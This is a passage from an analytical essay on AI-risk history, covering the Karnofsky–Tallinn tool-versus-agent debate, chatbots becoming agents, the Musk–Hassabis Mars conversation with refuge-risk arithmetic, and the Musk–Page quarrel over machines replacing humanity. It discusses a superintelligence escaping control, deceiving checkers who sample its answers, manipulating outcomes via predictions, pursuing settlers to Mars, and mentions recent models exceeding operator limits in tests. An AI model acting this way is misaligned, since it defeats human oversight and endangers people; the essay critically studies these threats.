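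Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was not sure there was a bomb, or that it would look anything like what they imagined. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of every possible action should take any of them. He sketched a program that would do the following:

1. Work out what the user wants.
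2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcomes by how well they fit what the user wants.
4. Display the best action and its likely consequences.

Google Maps does this for journeys. It shows you a route but doesn't drive the car, and you can ask for another route if you don't like the first.

Tallinn had two main objections. He thought such a program would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that carried out its recommendations. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queried it for which packets of data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also objected to the prediction step, asking what would stop the machine from causing damage while it looked for the answer to a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP.

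Karnofsky replied that people can predict the results of an action without taking it, and he saw no reason why a calculation on fixed data should interfere with the world. Tallinn was assuming that the machine could already act. But Karnofsky largely conceded the point about the master program, agreeing that adding one would probably be easy and that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was more worried about somebody using it to take over the world than about somebody letting it loose. He thought a greedy owner would ask it for superweapons first and would be afraid to let it rewrite itself.

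Tallinn and Karnofsky ended by disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's case against the institute needed three things to be true: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make a different kind of AGI. He put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, but took Karnofsky to be 99% confident of them. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people using narrower AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed. He also said that any prediction can be divided into as many conditions as you like, and that the institute's own scenario looked to him like a long chain of doubtful claims.

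### Why a tool would have no reason to escape

A year later Karnofsky (2012) made the argument publicly in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which appeared on LessWrong on 11 May and criticised the institute on several grounds. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part about tools. An agent and a tool both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then takes the action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the action.

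This would answer Chalmers if it worked, because his machine escapes in pursuit of its goals and Karnofsky's tool would have none. The tool would therefore have no reason to manipulate the people who read its output. Karnofsky insisted that it was not an unfriendly AI trapped in a box. He also noticed that Omohundro, in his argument about drives, defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts on them, which assumes the point in dispute. Chalmers had considered machines without goals of their own in 2010. He thought they might be a useful first step but an unstable arrangement, since people would eventually build autonomous machines too.

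At least one lab founder, Legg, may have shared Karnofsky's view. Karnofsky thought that Legg, in comments on one of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, "seem[ed] to be picturing something similar". But Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that Hassabis did not regard a tool as the obvious solution. Although this account is second-hand, it fits DeepMind's early work on programs that learned to play games by acting and receiving rewards.

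### Would people leave it as a tool?

Yudkowsky replied that most software, unlike Google Maps, acts without asking the user, which makes it easier to overlook. A computer does not ask permission each time it reallocates memory, and a car does not ask the driver before applying stability control. Programs that trade shares within microseconds would be useless if they had to wait for a person.

A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression in his own job. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many mistakes how to do this safely, but he still got surprises.

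If a program takes 1,000 steps in an hour and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals add almost three hours. Such delays create pressure to remove people from the process. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) described the same pressure across the economy, since machines that need fewer workers cost less to run. Their military example is from 2000, when the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. Even so, they listed both confinement and question-answering AI among the most promising safeguards for the medium term.

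Karnofsky anticipated the argument that people racing for power would build agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore the institute's theories of friendliness, so the answer was security measures to stop such people. This is a good objection to one use of the institute's research, but it does not make a world full of agents any safer. It also assumes that only reckless people would want to build agents.

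### When advice is dangerous

A machine that only gives advice could still do great damage if people follow its advice without understanding it. Deep Blue could recommend a chess move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users might have no way to check what the resulting protein would do. Yudkowsky argued that asking for an understandable explanation only creates another problem, because somebody then has to define a good explanation mathematically. Bostrom added that a plan with a terrible flaw does as much harm when a person carries it out as when a machine does.

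One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* worried about self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to be right is asked whether a bank will fail. The bank has a 20% chance of failing if the machine predicts survival, but a 95% chance if it predicts failure, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. The machine predicts failure because that answer has a 95% chance of being right, compared with 80% for predicting survival, and its prediction makes the bank much more likely to fail.

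Karnofsky's program would not necessarily manipulate people, since it scores the actions open to its user and not the effects of its own answers. But a reader of his objection noticed that the prediction step is ambiguous. The program could predict what happens if people take an action, or what happens if it recommends that action. It manipulates people only if it makes the second kind of prediction. A tool's safety could therefore depend on which prediction it makes, and "just answer the question" does not specify that.

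Yudkowsky did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but he said in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that calling a program a tool does not make the mathematics inside it much easier to get right. He wanted specialists to compare the designs and thought a tool might turn out to be the best.

Some questions also have answers that people can check without trusting the machine. Bostrom gave the example of mathematical proofs, since a simple mechanical procedure can check a proof that we may be unable to find. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way in November 2026. Where checking every answer takes too much work, people could check a random sample. If 5% of a machine's answers were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. But Bostrom warned that sampling does not show whether the answers nobody can check are right,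 because a deceptive machine could be honest only when it expected somebody to catch a lie. People cannot check most advice about how to run a country or build the next AI.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* thought tools were safer because people could see how they worked, and gave the example of a program that solves puzzles with fixed constraints. People can see how such a program works, but today's language models are much harder to inspect. Karnofsky's hope for "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning" has not come true in the simple form he described.

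### What happened to the tools

Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that connecting a car to Google Maps so that it drove itself was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Google had announced in October 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

He was more accurate about how machines with general ability would first reach the public. The chatbots of 2022 answered questions on almost any subject, took no actions, and showed little sign of pursuing a goal from one conversation to the next. Much of the earlier argument about danger rested on the assumption that a machine with such broad abilities would be an agent from the start.

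People soon turned the chatbots from tools into agents. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly asked the model for the next step towards a goal and then carried it out. It often got stuck, but it was very similar to Tallinn's master program. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that write and run code, browse the web, send email and buy things for their users. Language models lack the neat division Karnofsky described between working out an action and taking it, because the same line of text can be advice if a person reads it and an action if another program runs it. Whether a model is a tool or an agent therefore depends largely on what it is connected to.

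The people who predicted that tools would become agents were therefore right, and for the ordinary reasons they gave. This does not show that they were right about escape or extinction. In tests, some recent models have gone beyond limits their operators set, but none has been capable enough to overpower people. Tools also remain useful where answers are easy to check or actions would be hard to undo, and many agents still ask before doing something important.

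The large AI companies made the change openly, because customers wanted agents. Karnofsky had expected it to come from reckless programmers who would ignore any research on safety, but these companies employ safety researchers and train their models not to misuse the access they are given. Research on machines' goals has therefore influenced the people who build agents more than he expected, although most of their methods did not come from the Singularity Institute.

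## Would a settlement on Mars offer protection?

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 partly because he wanted to retire on Mars, and he has long argued that a settlement there would let humanity survive a disaster on Earth. In 2012 he explained this to Hassabis at SpaceX's rocket factory outside Los Angeles. In most accounts of the conversation, Hassabis answered that AI could follow people to Mars.

Writers now use this story to explain why Musk invested in DeepMind, and even why he wanted his own AI laboratory. But the published versions differ on whether Musk was already worried about AI when he met Hassabis.

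### Four accounts of one conversation

Vanity Fair told the story in 2017, about five years after the event, and Taylor quoted the article's opening in a recommendation. Isaacson (2023) adapted a second version from his biography of Musk for *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. *Ego, Fear and Money* told it again that December. Mallaby also told it while promoting his 2026 biography of Hassabis, at a Council on Foreign Relations event in the *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*.

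| Account | What Musk wants to escape | What Hassabis says about AI | How Musk responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanity Fair, quoted by Taylor | AI that "goes rogue", among other things | It would simply follow people to Mars | Stays worried, but says that in some scenarios it would not follow |
| Isaacson | A world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation | It is another threat to add to the list | Says nothing for almost a minute, then invests $5 million |
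| *Ego, Fear and Money* | Overpopulation and other dangers | The plan works unless superintelligent machines follow | Is speechless, and soon invests |
| Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Anything that goes wrong on Earth | It would build its own rocket and follow | Falls silent, then says he wants to do AI too |

In all four accounts, Musk presents Mars as a way to protect humanity and Hassabis talks about very powerful AI. The accounts differ on whether the danger was news to Musk. In Vanity Fair's version, Musk has already thought about it and offers Mars as a "bolt-hole", so Hassabis only points out a flaw in his plan. In the three later versions, Hassabis is the one who brings up the danger. In an interview for Persuasion, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby also dated Musk's declared terror of AI to Musk's first meeting with Hassabis.

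In Isaacson's version, Musk lists the disasters that make Mars worth settling, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. Taken literally, this makes AI another reason to go to Mars, which is nearly the opposite of saying that AI would follow people there. Yet Isaacson had heard Musk make the second argument while interviewing him on stage in San Francisco in October 2014. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported Musk's view that Mars would be a poor escape route. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that an apocalypse "may follow people from Earth".

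All four accounts probably come from Musk, Hassabis or both, since none of them mentions anyone else taking part. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, Mallaby interviewed him at length, and The New York Times quotes him on how he met Thiel. These three later accounts may therefore share a source, and in each of them Hassabis sees what Musk has missed. Vanity Fair's earlier account gives Musk more credit and includes a comment from him, but it is also a recollection.

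No known record from 2012 confirms any of the four. The closest record is an interview Musk gave CNBC on 17 June 2014, which Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. The interviewer, Kelly Evans, suggested escaping to Mars if there was no other option. Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly."

Within about two years of the conversation, Musk held the view that Hassabis had reportedly put to him, but he didn't mention Hassabis and could have thought of it himself. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* took the remark to mean that Musk no longer saw Mars as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". That reading is consistent with Musk having changed his mind, but it doesn't show when. The conversation probably happened, and Hassabis probably did make the point about AI following people to Mars. It is unclear whether Musk already feared AI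 before they spoke.

### The investment in DeepMind

Isaacson writes that Musk decided Hassabis might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. *Ego, Fear and Money* reports that in doing so Musk broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run.

Musk's motive is better evidenced than the conversation. In the CNBC interview, he said he had not been trying to make a return on DeepMind or on Vicarious, the other AGI company that Founders Fund backed. He said he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on". Fortune (2017) traced the DeepMind investment to the same worry about dangerous AI. But Musk was speaking five months after Google bought DeepMind, and he had made money on the sale. His statement is an early recollection of why he invested rather than a record of his thinking at the time.

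A small shareholder can learn what a laboratory is doing but usually cannot make it stop. Musk's investment may even have helped lead Google to buy DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk described the company to Page a few weeks after talking with Hassabis. millicosm, drawing on Mallaby's book, wrote that Musk bragged to Page about his stake and that this possibly prompted Google to buy.

When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to arrange a rival purchase. Mallaby says Hassabis turned him down because Musk had no serious computing power. The sale to Google ended Musk's stake, so he watched DeepMind as an investor for two years at most.

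At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby described these events as if they happened in quick succession. In his account, Musk falls silent, says he wants to do AI too, and tries to buy the company. Isaacson puts more than a year between the conversation and the bid. Mallaby also gives Musk a less flattering motive, the wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century.

Musk may have tried to buy DeepMind because he feared what Google would do with it. He was already arguing with Page about whether machines should be allowed to replace people, and he would not have needed to buy the company just to monitor it. The record doesn't show how much of the bid came from fear and how much from ambition.

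### When a refuge helps

A refuge saves people only from disasters that do not reach it. Three probabilities make this exact:

- p is the chance that a disaster destroys humanity on Earth.
- f is the chance that the same disaster also reaches Mars.
- q is the chance that the settlement fails for some other reason, if the disaster does not reach it.

The chance of losing both worlds is then:

p × (f + (1 − f) × q)

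Without a settlement, the chance of extinction is p. A settlement on Mars therefore lowers it by p × (1 − f) × (1 − q). The table uses a made-up p of 0.1 and compares a sturdy settlement with a fragile one.

| Chance that the disaster reaches Mars (f) | Chance of losing both, sturdy settlement (q = 0.1) | Chance of losing both, fragile settlement (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
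| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the disaster never reaches Mars, a sturdy settlement there cuts the risk by nine tenths. If the disaster has an even chance of reaching Mars, the reduction is a little less than half. If the disaster always reaches Mars, the settlement offers no protection, however sturdy it is. A fragile settlement offers little protection in any of these cases.

Hassabis's objection amounts to saying that f is close to 1 for a superintelligence. The objection doesn't apply to asteroids, because each kind of disaster has its own f. Suppose half of the 0.1 risk comes from AI, which reaches Mars nine times in ten, and half from other disasters, which reach it one time in ten. With q at 0.1, the settlement lowers the total risk from 0.1 to 0.055, but nine tenths of that reduction comes from protection against the other disasters.

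The formula leaves out any danger that the settlement itself creates. Earth and Mars could go to war, and a settlement with its own laboratories would be another place where somebody might build a dangerous machine. Either would raise p.

### Would a superintelligence follow people to Mars?

A program could reach Mars by radio if the settlers had a receiver. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, counts slow communication as an advantage because it limits the spread of dangerous information. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. At 15 minutes each way, an attacker on Earth who had to wait for each reply could make only 48 attempts a day. The delay would also make it harder to persuade a settler to do something.

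The delay would do much less to stop a machine from sending a copy of itself to Mars. A program of a trillion bytes, sent over a link that carries 100 million bits a second, would arrive in about 22 hours plus the delay. Once it was running on a computer on Mars, it would work there at full speed. The settlers could switch off their receivers, but they would have to realise in time that something had gone wrong on Earth, and a clever machine would have a reason to hide it from them. They would also have to give up news, software updates and messages from their families. This reverses Chalmers's problem of the leaky box, since the people are inside and the machine is outside, but the people still have reasons to open it.

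Mars would also be an unusually easy place for a hostile program to kill people. On Earth, someone who loses control of a building's computers can walk outside, but settlers on Mars would depend on machines for air, pressure, heat and water. A program that controlled those machines could kill the settlers without weapons.

A dangerous AI might be on Mars from the start, because settlers would be short of labour and would probably use AI and robots more than people on Earth do. Musk expects humanoid robots to outnumber people by at least five to one, and perhaps ten to one, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval. A fault in a model used on both planets could appear on both without spreading from one to the other.

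A settlement that needs deliveries from Earth will run out of medicine, spare parts or microchips if the ships stop. Any disaster that ends civilisation on Earth would therefore also end the settlement, so f is 1. A commenter on *The goodness of being multi-planetary* pointed out that nobody has built a self-supporting settlement even in Antarctica, which has breathable air and plenty of water.

Omohundro's argument about drives suggests two reasons why a machine would pursue people to Mars. Mars contains matter and energy that would be useful for almost any goal, and the survivors might build a rival machine or find a way to attack. A machine that already controlled Earth's industry would need only a small share of its resources to send a few rockets and remove that threat.

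Distance would give the settlers some warning of a physical attack. Good opportunities to launch from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months, and the flight usually takes six to nine months. The Oxford post argues that spreading out gives people more time to respond, especially if they go on to settle other parts of the solar system. But a small settlement would have trouble using that time to prepare a defense against an attacker with a whole planet's factories. The post accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone.

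Musk told Vanity Fair that there were scenarios in which AI would not follow. Some are easy to imagine:

- Somebody asks an AI to design a pathogen, and the disease kills everyone on Earth. The AI has no plans of its own and stops when the power fails.
- AI systems drive a war that destroys the power stations and data centres they run on.
- A machine has a goal it can achieve for good, which was Yudkowsky's exception to the drive to survive, so it might not care about Mars.

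Mars could help a great deal in the first case. A spacecraft is a natural quarantine, as the Oxford post says, because a disease would usually show itself during the months of travel. In the first two cases, AI causes the disaster without being a superintelligence that survives it. Musk is therefore right that f is below 1 for AI disasters as a group, but Hassabis's reply is still strong when applied to the machine he said he was trying to build.

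### Mars as insurance

Bostrom's definition of existential risk helps explain why a second planet appeals to people. A disaster that killed everyone on Earth would not cause extinction if a settlement survived, and it would not be existential at all if the settlers could eventually rebuild. But it would still be existential if the only survivors were a few thousand people who could never leave their domes, because humanity would have lost most of its potential even if they lived there for a million years.

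The physicist Stephen Hawking was the best-known supporter of this kind of insurance apart from Musk. The Economist, which the Oxford post quotes, summarised his warning that people on a single planet were "sitting ducks" for an engineered virus, a nuclear war or a malevolent AI. In 2017 Hawking said that spreading out "may be the only thing that saves us from ourselves" (Segarra, 2017, *Stephen Hawking*). He wanted astronauts on the Moon by 2020 and on Mars by 2025, but neither happened.

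Distance would help with the dangers on Hawking's list, with one possible exception. The idea of protection "from ourselves" is also weak, because the settlers would be people. A commenter on the Oxford post argued that we carry the causes of human-made disasters wherever we go. The post's reply was that a vaccine is worth having even though it doesn't improve human nature either.

The Economist called the fear "claptrap", arguing that extinction means killing everyone and that neither diseases nor wars do that. The Oxford post answered that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that people deliberately design weapons to get around defences. It also argued that a second world would at least halve the total risk, then turned to disasters that threaten both worlds. By the formula above, with q at 0.1, a second world at least halves the risk only if f is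 below about 0.44.

The disasters least likely to reach Mars are also the rarest. The post estimated that the chance of human extinction from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is probably no more than about one in a million each year, or 0.01% over a century. A sturdy settlement completely safe from these disasters would lower the chance of extinction by 0.009 percentage points.

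If, for illustration, AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity on Earth in the same century and f is 0.95, the settlement would lower the chance of extinction by 0.225 percentage points, 25 times as much as it would for asteroids. So even if Hassabis is nearly always right, the remaining cases could be a better argument for Mars than asteroids are.

They are still a poor argument for Mars as the main defence against AI. If safety research cut the chance of an AI disaster from 5% to 4%, it would do more than four times as much good as the settlement, and would also help people on Earth. The Oxford post similarly compares refuges with work on particular dangers. Its best argument for refuges is that they can also protect people from dangers nobody has thought of.

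Refuges on Earth would be much cheaper. One commenter thought that even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, Earth would seem like paradise compared with Mars, and that anyone who could kill the people in every bunker and submarine could also kill the settlers on Mars. The reply was that engineers who learned to build sealed, self-sufficient habitats for Mars could build them on Earth as well. This is a good reason to develop the technology, but the habitats could protect people without anyone leaving Earth.

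### How Musk's case for Mars changed

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that the first people could go to Mars in ten to twelve years, meaning between 2024 and 2026. By December 2026 nobody had gone. In the same interview he said that AI would chase them there, so at that point Mars was mainly insurance against other disasters.

By the spring of 2023, Musk was again linking Mars to the risk from AI. Isaacson, who visited him in Austin, describes him speculating about how long people had to build a lasting settlement on Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing," Musk said. He also said that he needed to work on making AI safe, and that this was why he was starting an AI company.

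Musk's hurry makes sense only if he no longer thought AI would always follow people to Mars. If it always does (f = 1), a settlement finished before the apocalypse is no better than one finished after it. He may have had in mind the scenarios he mentioned to Vanity Fair, but Isaacson doesn't record him explaining why a machine that had destroyed civilisation on Earth would leave the settlers alone.

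Timing is an even bigger problem for the plan. At an event for young AI founders in San Francisco in 2025, Musk said he hoped Mars could become self-sufficient in about 30 years, or around 2055, meaning that the settlement would keep growing if deliveries from Earth stopped. If that estimate and Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI are both right, the settlement will depend on Earth for about 25 years after AGI arrives. A disaster on Earth during that time would probably end the settlement, whether or not an AI followed people to Mars.

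According to Minval, Musk also said at that event that a self-sufficient civilisation on Mars would greatly extend the life of both biological and digital minds. This differs from the case for Mars in the 2012 accounts, because he now hoped to preserve machine minds there too.

Musk had long warned that humanity might turn out to be only a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In 2026 he went further and said that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could be part of humanity's success, though he was still concerned about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). By then he had merged xAI into SpaceX, so the same company was building both AI and the rockets to Mars, and the machine Hassabis had imagined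 would no longer need to build its own rocket.

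## Who should control such a machine, and would it matter if it replaced us?

Musk worried about who would own a superintelligence as well as what it might do. In 2013 the most likely owner was his friend Larry Page, who ran Google. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and late at night they argued about whether it would be bad if machines replaced humanity. Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for thinking it would, and Musk has since testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

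### When did they quarrel, and what did Page say?

The best account of the quarrel comes from an eyewitness, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others in 2014 to work on dangers from technology. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) dates the quarrel to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his wife gave in the Napa Valley. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued into the early hours while more and more guests gathered to listen.

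In Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He argued that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page was more worried that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia, or that the military would take AI over.

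Isaacson puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In his version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental and asked why machine consciousness would not be just as valuable.

The evidence for 2015 is better. Tegmark was there and gives the day. *Ego, Fear and Money*, whose reporters spoke to two guests, also dates the party to July 2015 and calls it Musk's 44th birthday, which fits his birth in June 1971. The two men had been having this argument for years, so they may have had a similar one at an earlier party.

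The date matters because Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain why Musk was dismayed, at the end of 2013, to hear that Google was buying DeepMind. A quarrel in July 2015 would be too late to explain that. But Musk already distrusted Page's judgement before the party. Fortune quotes Ashlee Vance, whose biography of Musk came out in May 2015, as writing that Musk thought Page might naively be working on "the end of mankind and some evil AI".

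Page's position also gets harsher in the later accounts. In *Ego, Fear and Money*, he expected that people would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

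Thinking a disaster is very unlikely is quite different from thinking it would be fine. Page may have expressed both views on different nights, but Tegmark, who published his account within about two years, remembered the milder one. Tegmark had no obvious reason to protect Page, since he shared Musk's worry and Musk had promised money for research at Tegmark's institute six months before the party.

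Page's side of the argument is known almost entirely from other people's accounts. In one of his few public remarks on a related subject, he told the interviewer Charlie Rose at a TED event in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Page said Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which he called "a worthy goal". The remark suggests that he cared whether humanity survived, but it is weak evidence of what he thought about AI, because he was complimenting a friend on stage.

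### Musk's version in court

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit he had helped to found. He began testifying in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk placed the decisive conversation with Page in 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI existed because of the insult. Musk said he had wanted an open-source non-profit, the opposite of Google.

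Musk said this under oath, but it also helped his case, because turning OpenAI into a business looked more like a betrayal if he had founded it as a rebuke to a careless company that wanted profit. He did not invent the story for the jury, though, since he had given the television host Tucker Carlson much the same explanation in April 2023, before he sued. In that version, he mentioned late-night talks at Page's house instead of the insult.

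The insult can't be the whole reason, because Musk was already trying to do something about AI. He says that he met President Obama in May 2015, two months before the party, to warn him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). That would have been a reason to start a rival laboratory even if Page had not insulted him.

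Savitt's questions implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman had as much at stake in the trial as Musk did, but *Ego, Fear and Money* had already reported in 2023, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Musk planned in late 2017 to take control of OpenAI and join it to Tesla. Quite possibly, Musk was frightened of AI and also wanted to own it.

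The friendship may have ended over hiring rather than philosophy. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, for OpenAI. As Sutskever's employer, Page could have been angry about that whatever he thought about machines replacing humans.

The court did not decide who was right about any of this. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). On 18 May, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit for suing was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk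 in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

The verdict is therefore no evidence about what Page said. OpenAI's lawyers had little reason to defend him and spent their time on Musk's motives.

### Does value depend on being human?

Page's insult comes from the argument over how people treat animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. They argued that it is as arbitrary to ignore pain because of the sufferer's species as it is to ignore it because of the sufferer's race. Page extended this to minds that run on silicon. His case, as others report it, looks something like this:

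1. A person's life is valuable because of what happens in it, such as experience, understanding and love.
2. A machine could have all of those things.
3. A future full of such machines could therefore be as good as a human future, or much better.
4. So it would not matter if they replaced us.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known argument for the second step. Tegmark credits the book with inspiring a whole generation of people who think like Page. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and can compare each simulated layer with the original. If the patient never notices a difference, it is hard to say when the person disappeared.

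Chalmers later sharpened the argument by supposing that the patient's experience did fade as chips replaced the neurons. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the patient would still insist that colours looked as bright as ever. The patient would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about their own experience. Chalmers thought this much less plausible than the experience staying. This is a good argument about machines that copy the workings of a brain in detail. It is much weaker for machines built in a completely different way, and nobody was planning to build a superintelligence by copying one patient's brain.

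Moravec also thought of the machines as humanity's children, and parents expect their children to take over eventually. The comparison is comforting partly because children usually love some of the things their parents love, and partly because they wait to take over. A machine that killed its makers to use their atoms would neither wait nor care about the things they loved.

In a 2005 book, the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war that would kill billions, fought between "Cosmists," who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans," who would want to stop them. De Garis had misgivings but sided with the Cosmists because he thought it would be a tragedy never to build something so much greater than ourselves.

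Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped run the institute in Lugano where Legg did his PhD, was calmer. In a 2012 talk he encouraged his audience to see humanity as a stepping stone, and not the last one, on the universe's path to greater complexity. In 2011, answering questions for the same LessWrong series as Legg, he said he thought any attempt to ensure that people built only provably friendly AIs was doomed, because people would give their machines all sorts of conflicting goals. He expected competition to determine which goals spread, and the survivors to define in hindsight which values were good.

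This resembles the remark about the best intelligence winning, and it is the weakest part of the case. "Best" here only means best at winning. If the survivors decide what counts as good, every outcome is good, including one in which Omohundro's chess robot controls the galaxy. By the same reasoning, it would have been good if bacteria had killed off everything else, so the argument gives nobody a reason to look forward to machines in particular.

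In a 2015 talk, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supposed that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so terrible if some other intelligence came after humans. *My cover story in Jacobin*, which quotes the talk, adds that he later said "we should not resist succession". The journalist David A. Price calls people with this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Sutton's question is fair, since evolution would almost certainly replace humans with another form of intelligent life even if nobody built AGI. But that doesn't make it acceptable for AI to kill us, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't make murder acceptable.

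### Would the successors have anything worth having?

Musk reportedly replied to Page that he was pro-human and liked humanity. This expresses loyalty and wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already feel it. His remark about the flicker of light is closer to an argument, but it concedes a lot to Page, because if consciousness is what makes humanity precious, conscious machines would preserve it.

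It therefore matters a great deal whether the successors would be conscious, a question Page had called a red herring at dinner. Tegmark does not record why. Page may have meant that consciousness makes no difference to what a machine can do, and he would have been right, as chess programs show. If he meant that it makes no difference to whether the machines would be worthy successors, he was giving up the best argument for his own view.

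In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". He had explained in 2004 how competition might produce such a society. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes and friendship. If minds that spend no time on these things do more work, they will gradually replace the minds that do. Consciousness could disappear in the same way if it turned out to be a luxury. So if Page did want many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, the competition might remove what would have made the winners valuable.

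A future of conscious machines could also be disappointing. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts and that leaving out just one could ruin the result. His example was a mind with all our other values but no boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A defender of Page could answer that this is worthless only by human standards, which are what the dispute is about. But calling the machines' future better also requires a standard, and Page was using one when he said that life ought to spread through the galaxy.

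Some made-up numbers show how confident Page would have needed to be. If the successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, and conscious successors have a 50% chance of valuing anything worth valuing, then replacing humanity has a 25% chance of turning out well. Even if both chances are 95%, there is still about a 10% chance of losing everything of value. In Tegmark's account, Page said the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. No surviving account of the quarrel gives his reason.

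A bigger problem with the argument is that the fourth step does not follow from the third, even if the machines would be wonderful. About seven billion people were alive in 2015, and most of them did not want to die. Killing a person is wrong even if a happier person takes their place. It would also be wrong to kill a conscious machine to make room for a better one, so this objection does not depend on species. Someone could agree with Page that machine minds can matter as much as ours and still want every safeguard Musk was asking for.

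Page's worry about delay is also weak by his own standards, because the more wonderful someone expects the digital future to be, the more careful they should be not to ruin it. If a digital civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would shorten it by one part in a hundred million. Ten years of safety research would be worth the wait if it raised the chance of reaching that future by more than that. Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2003.

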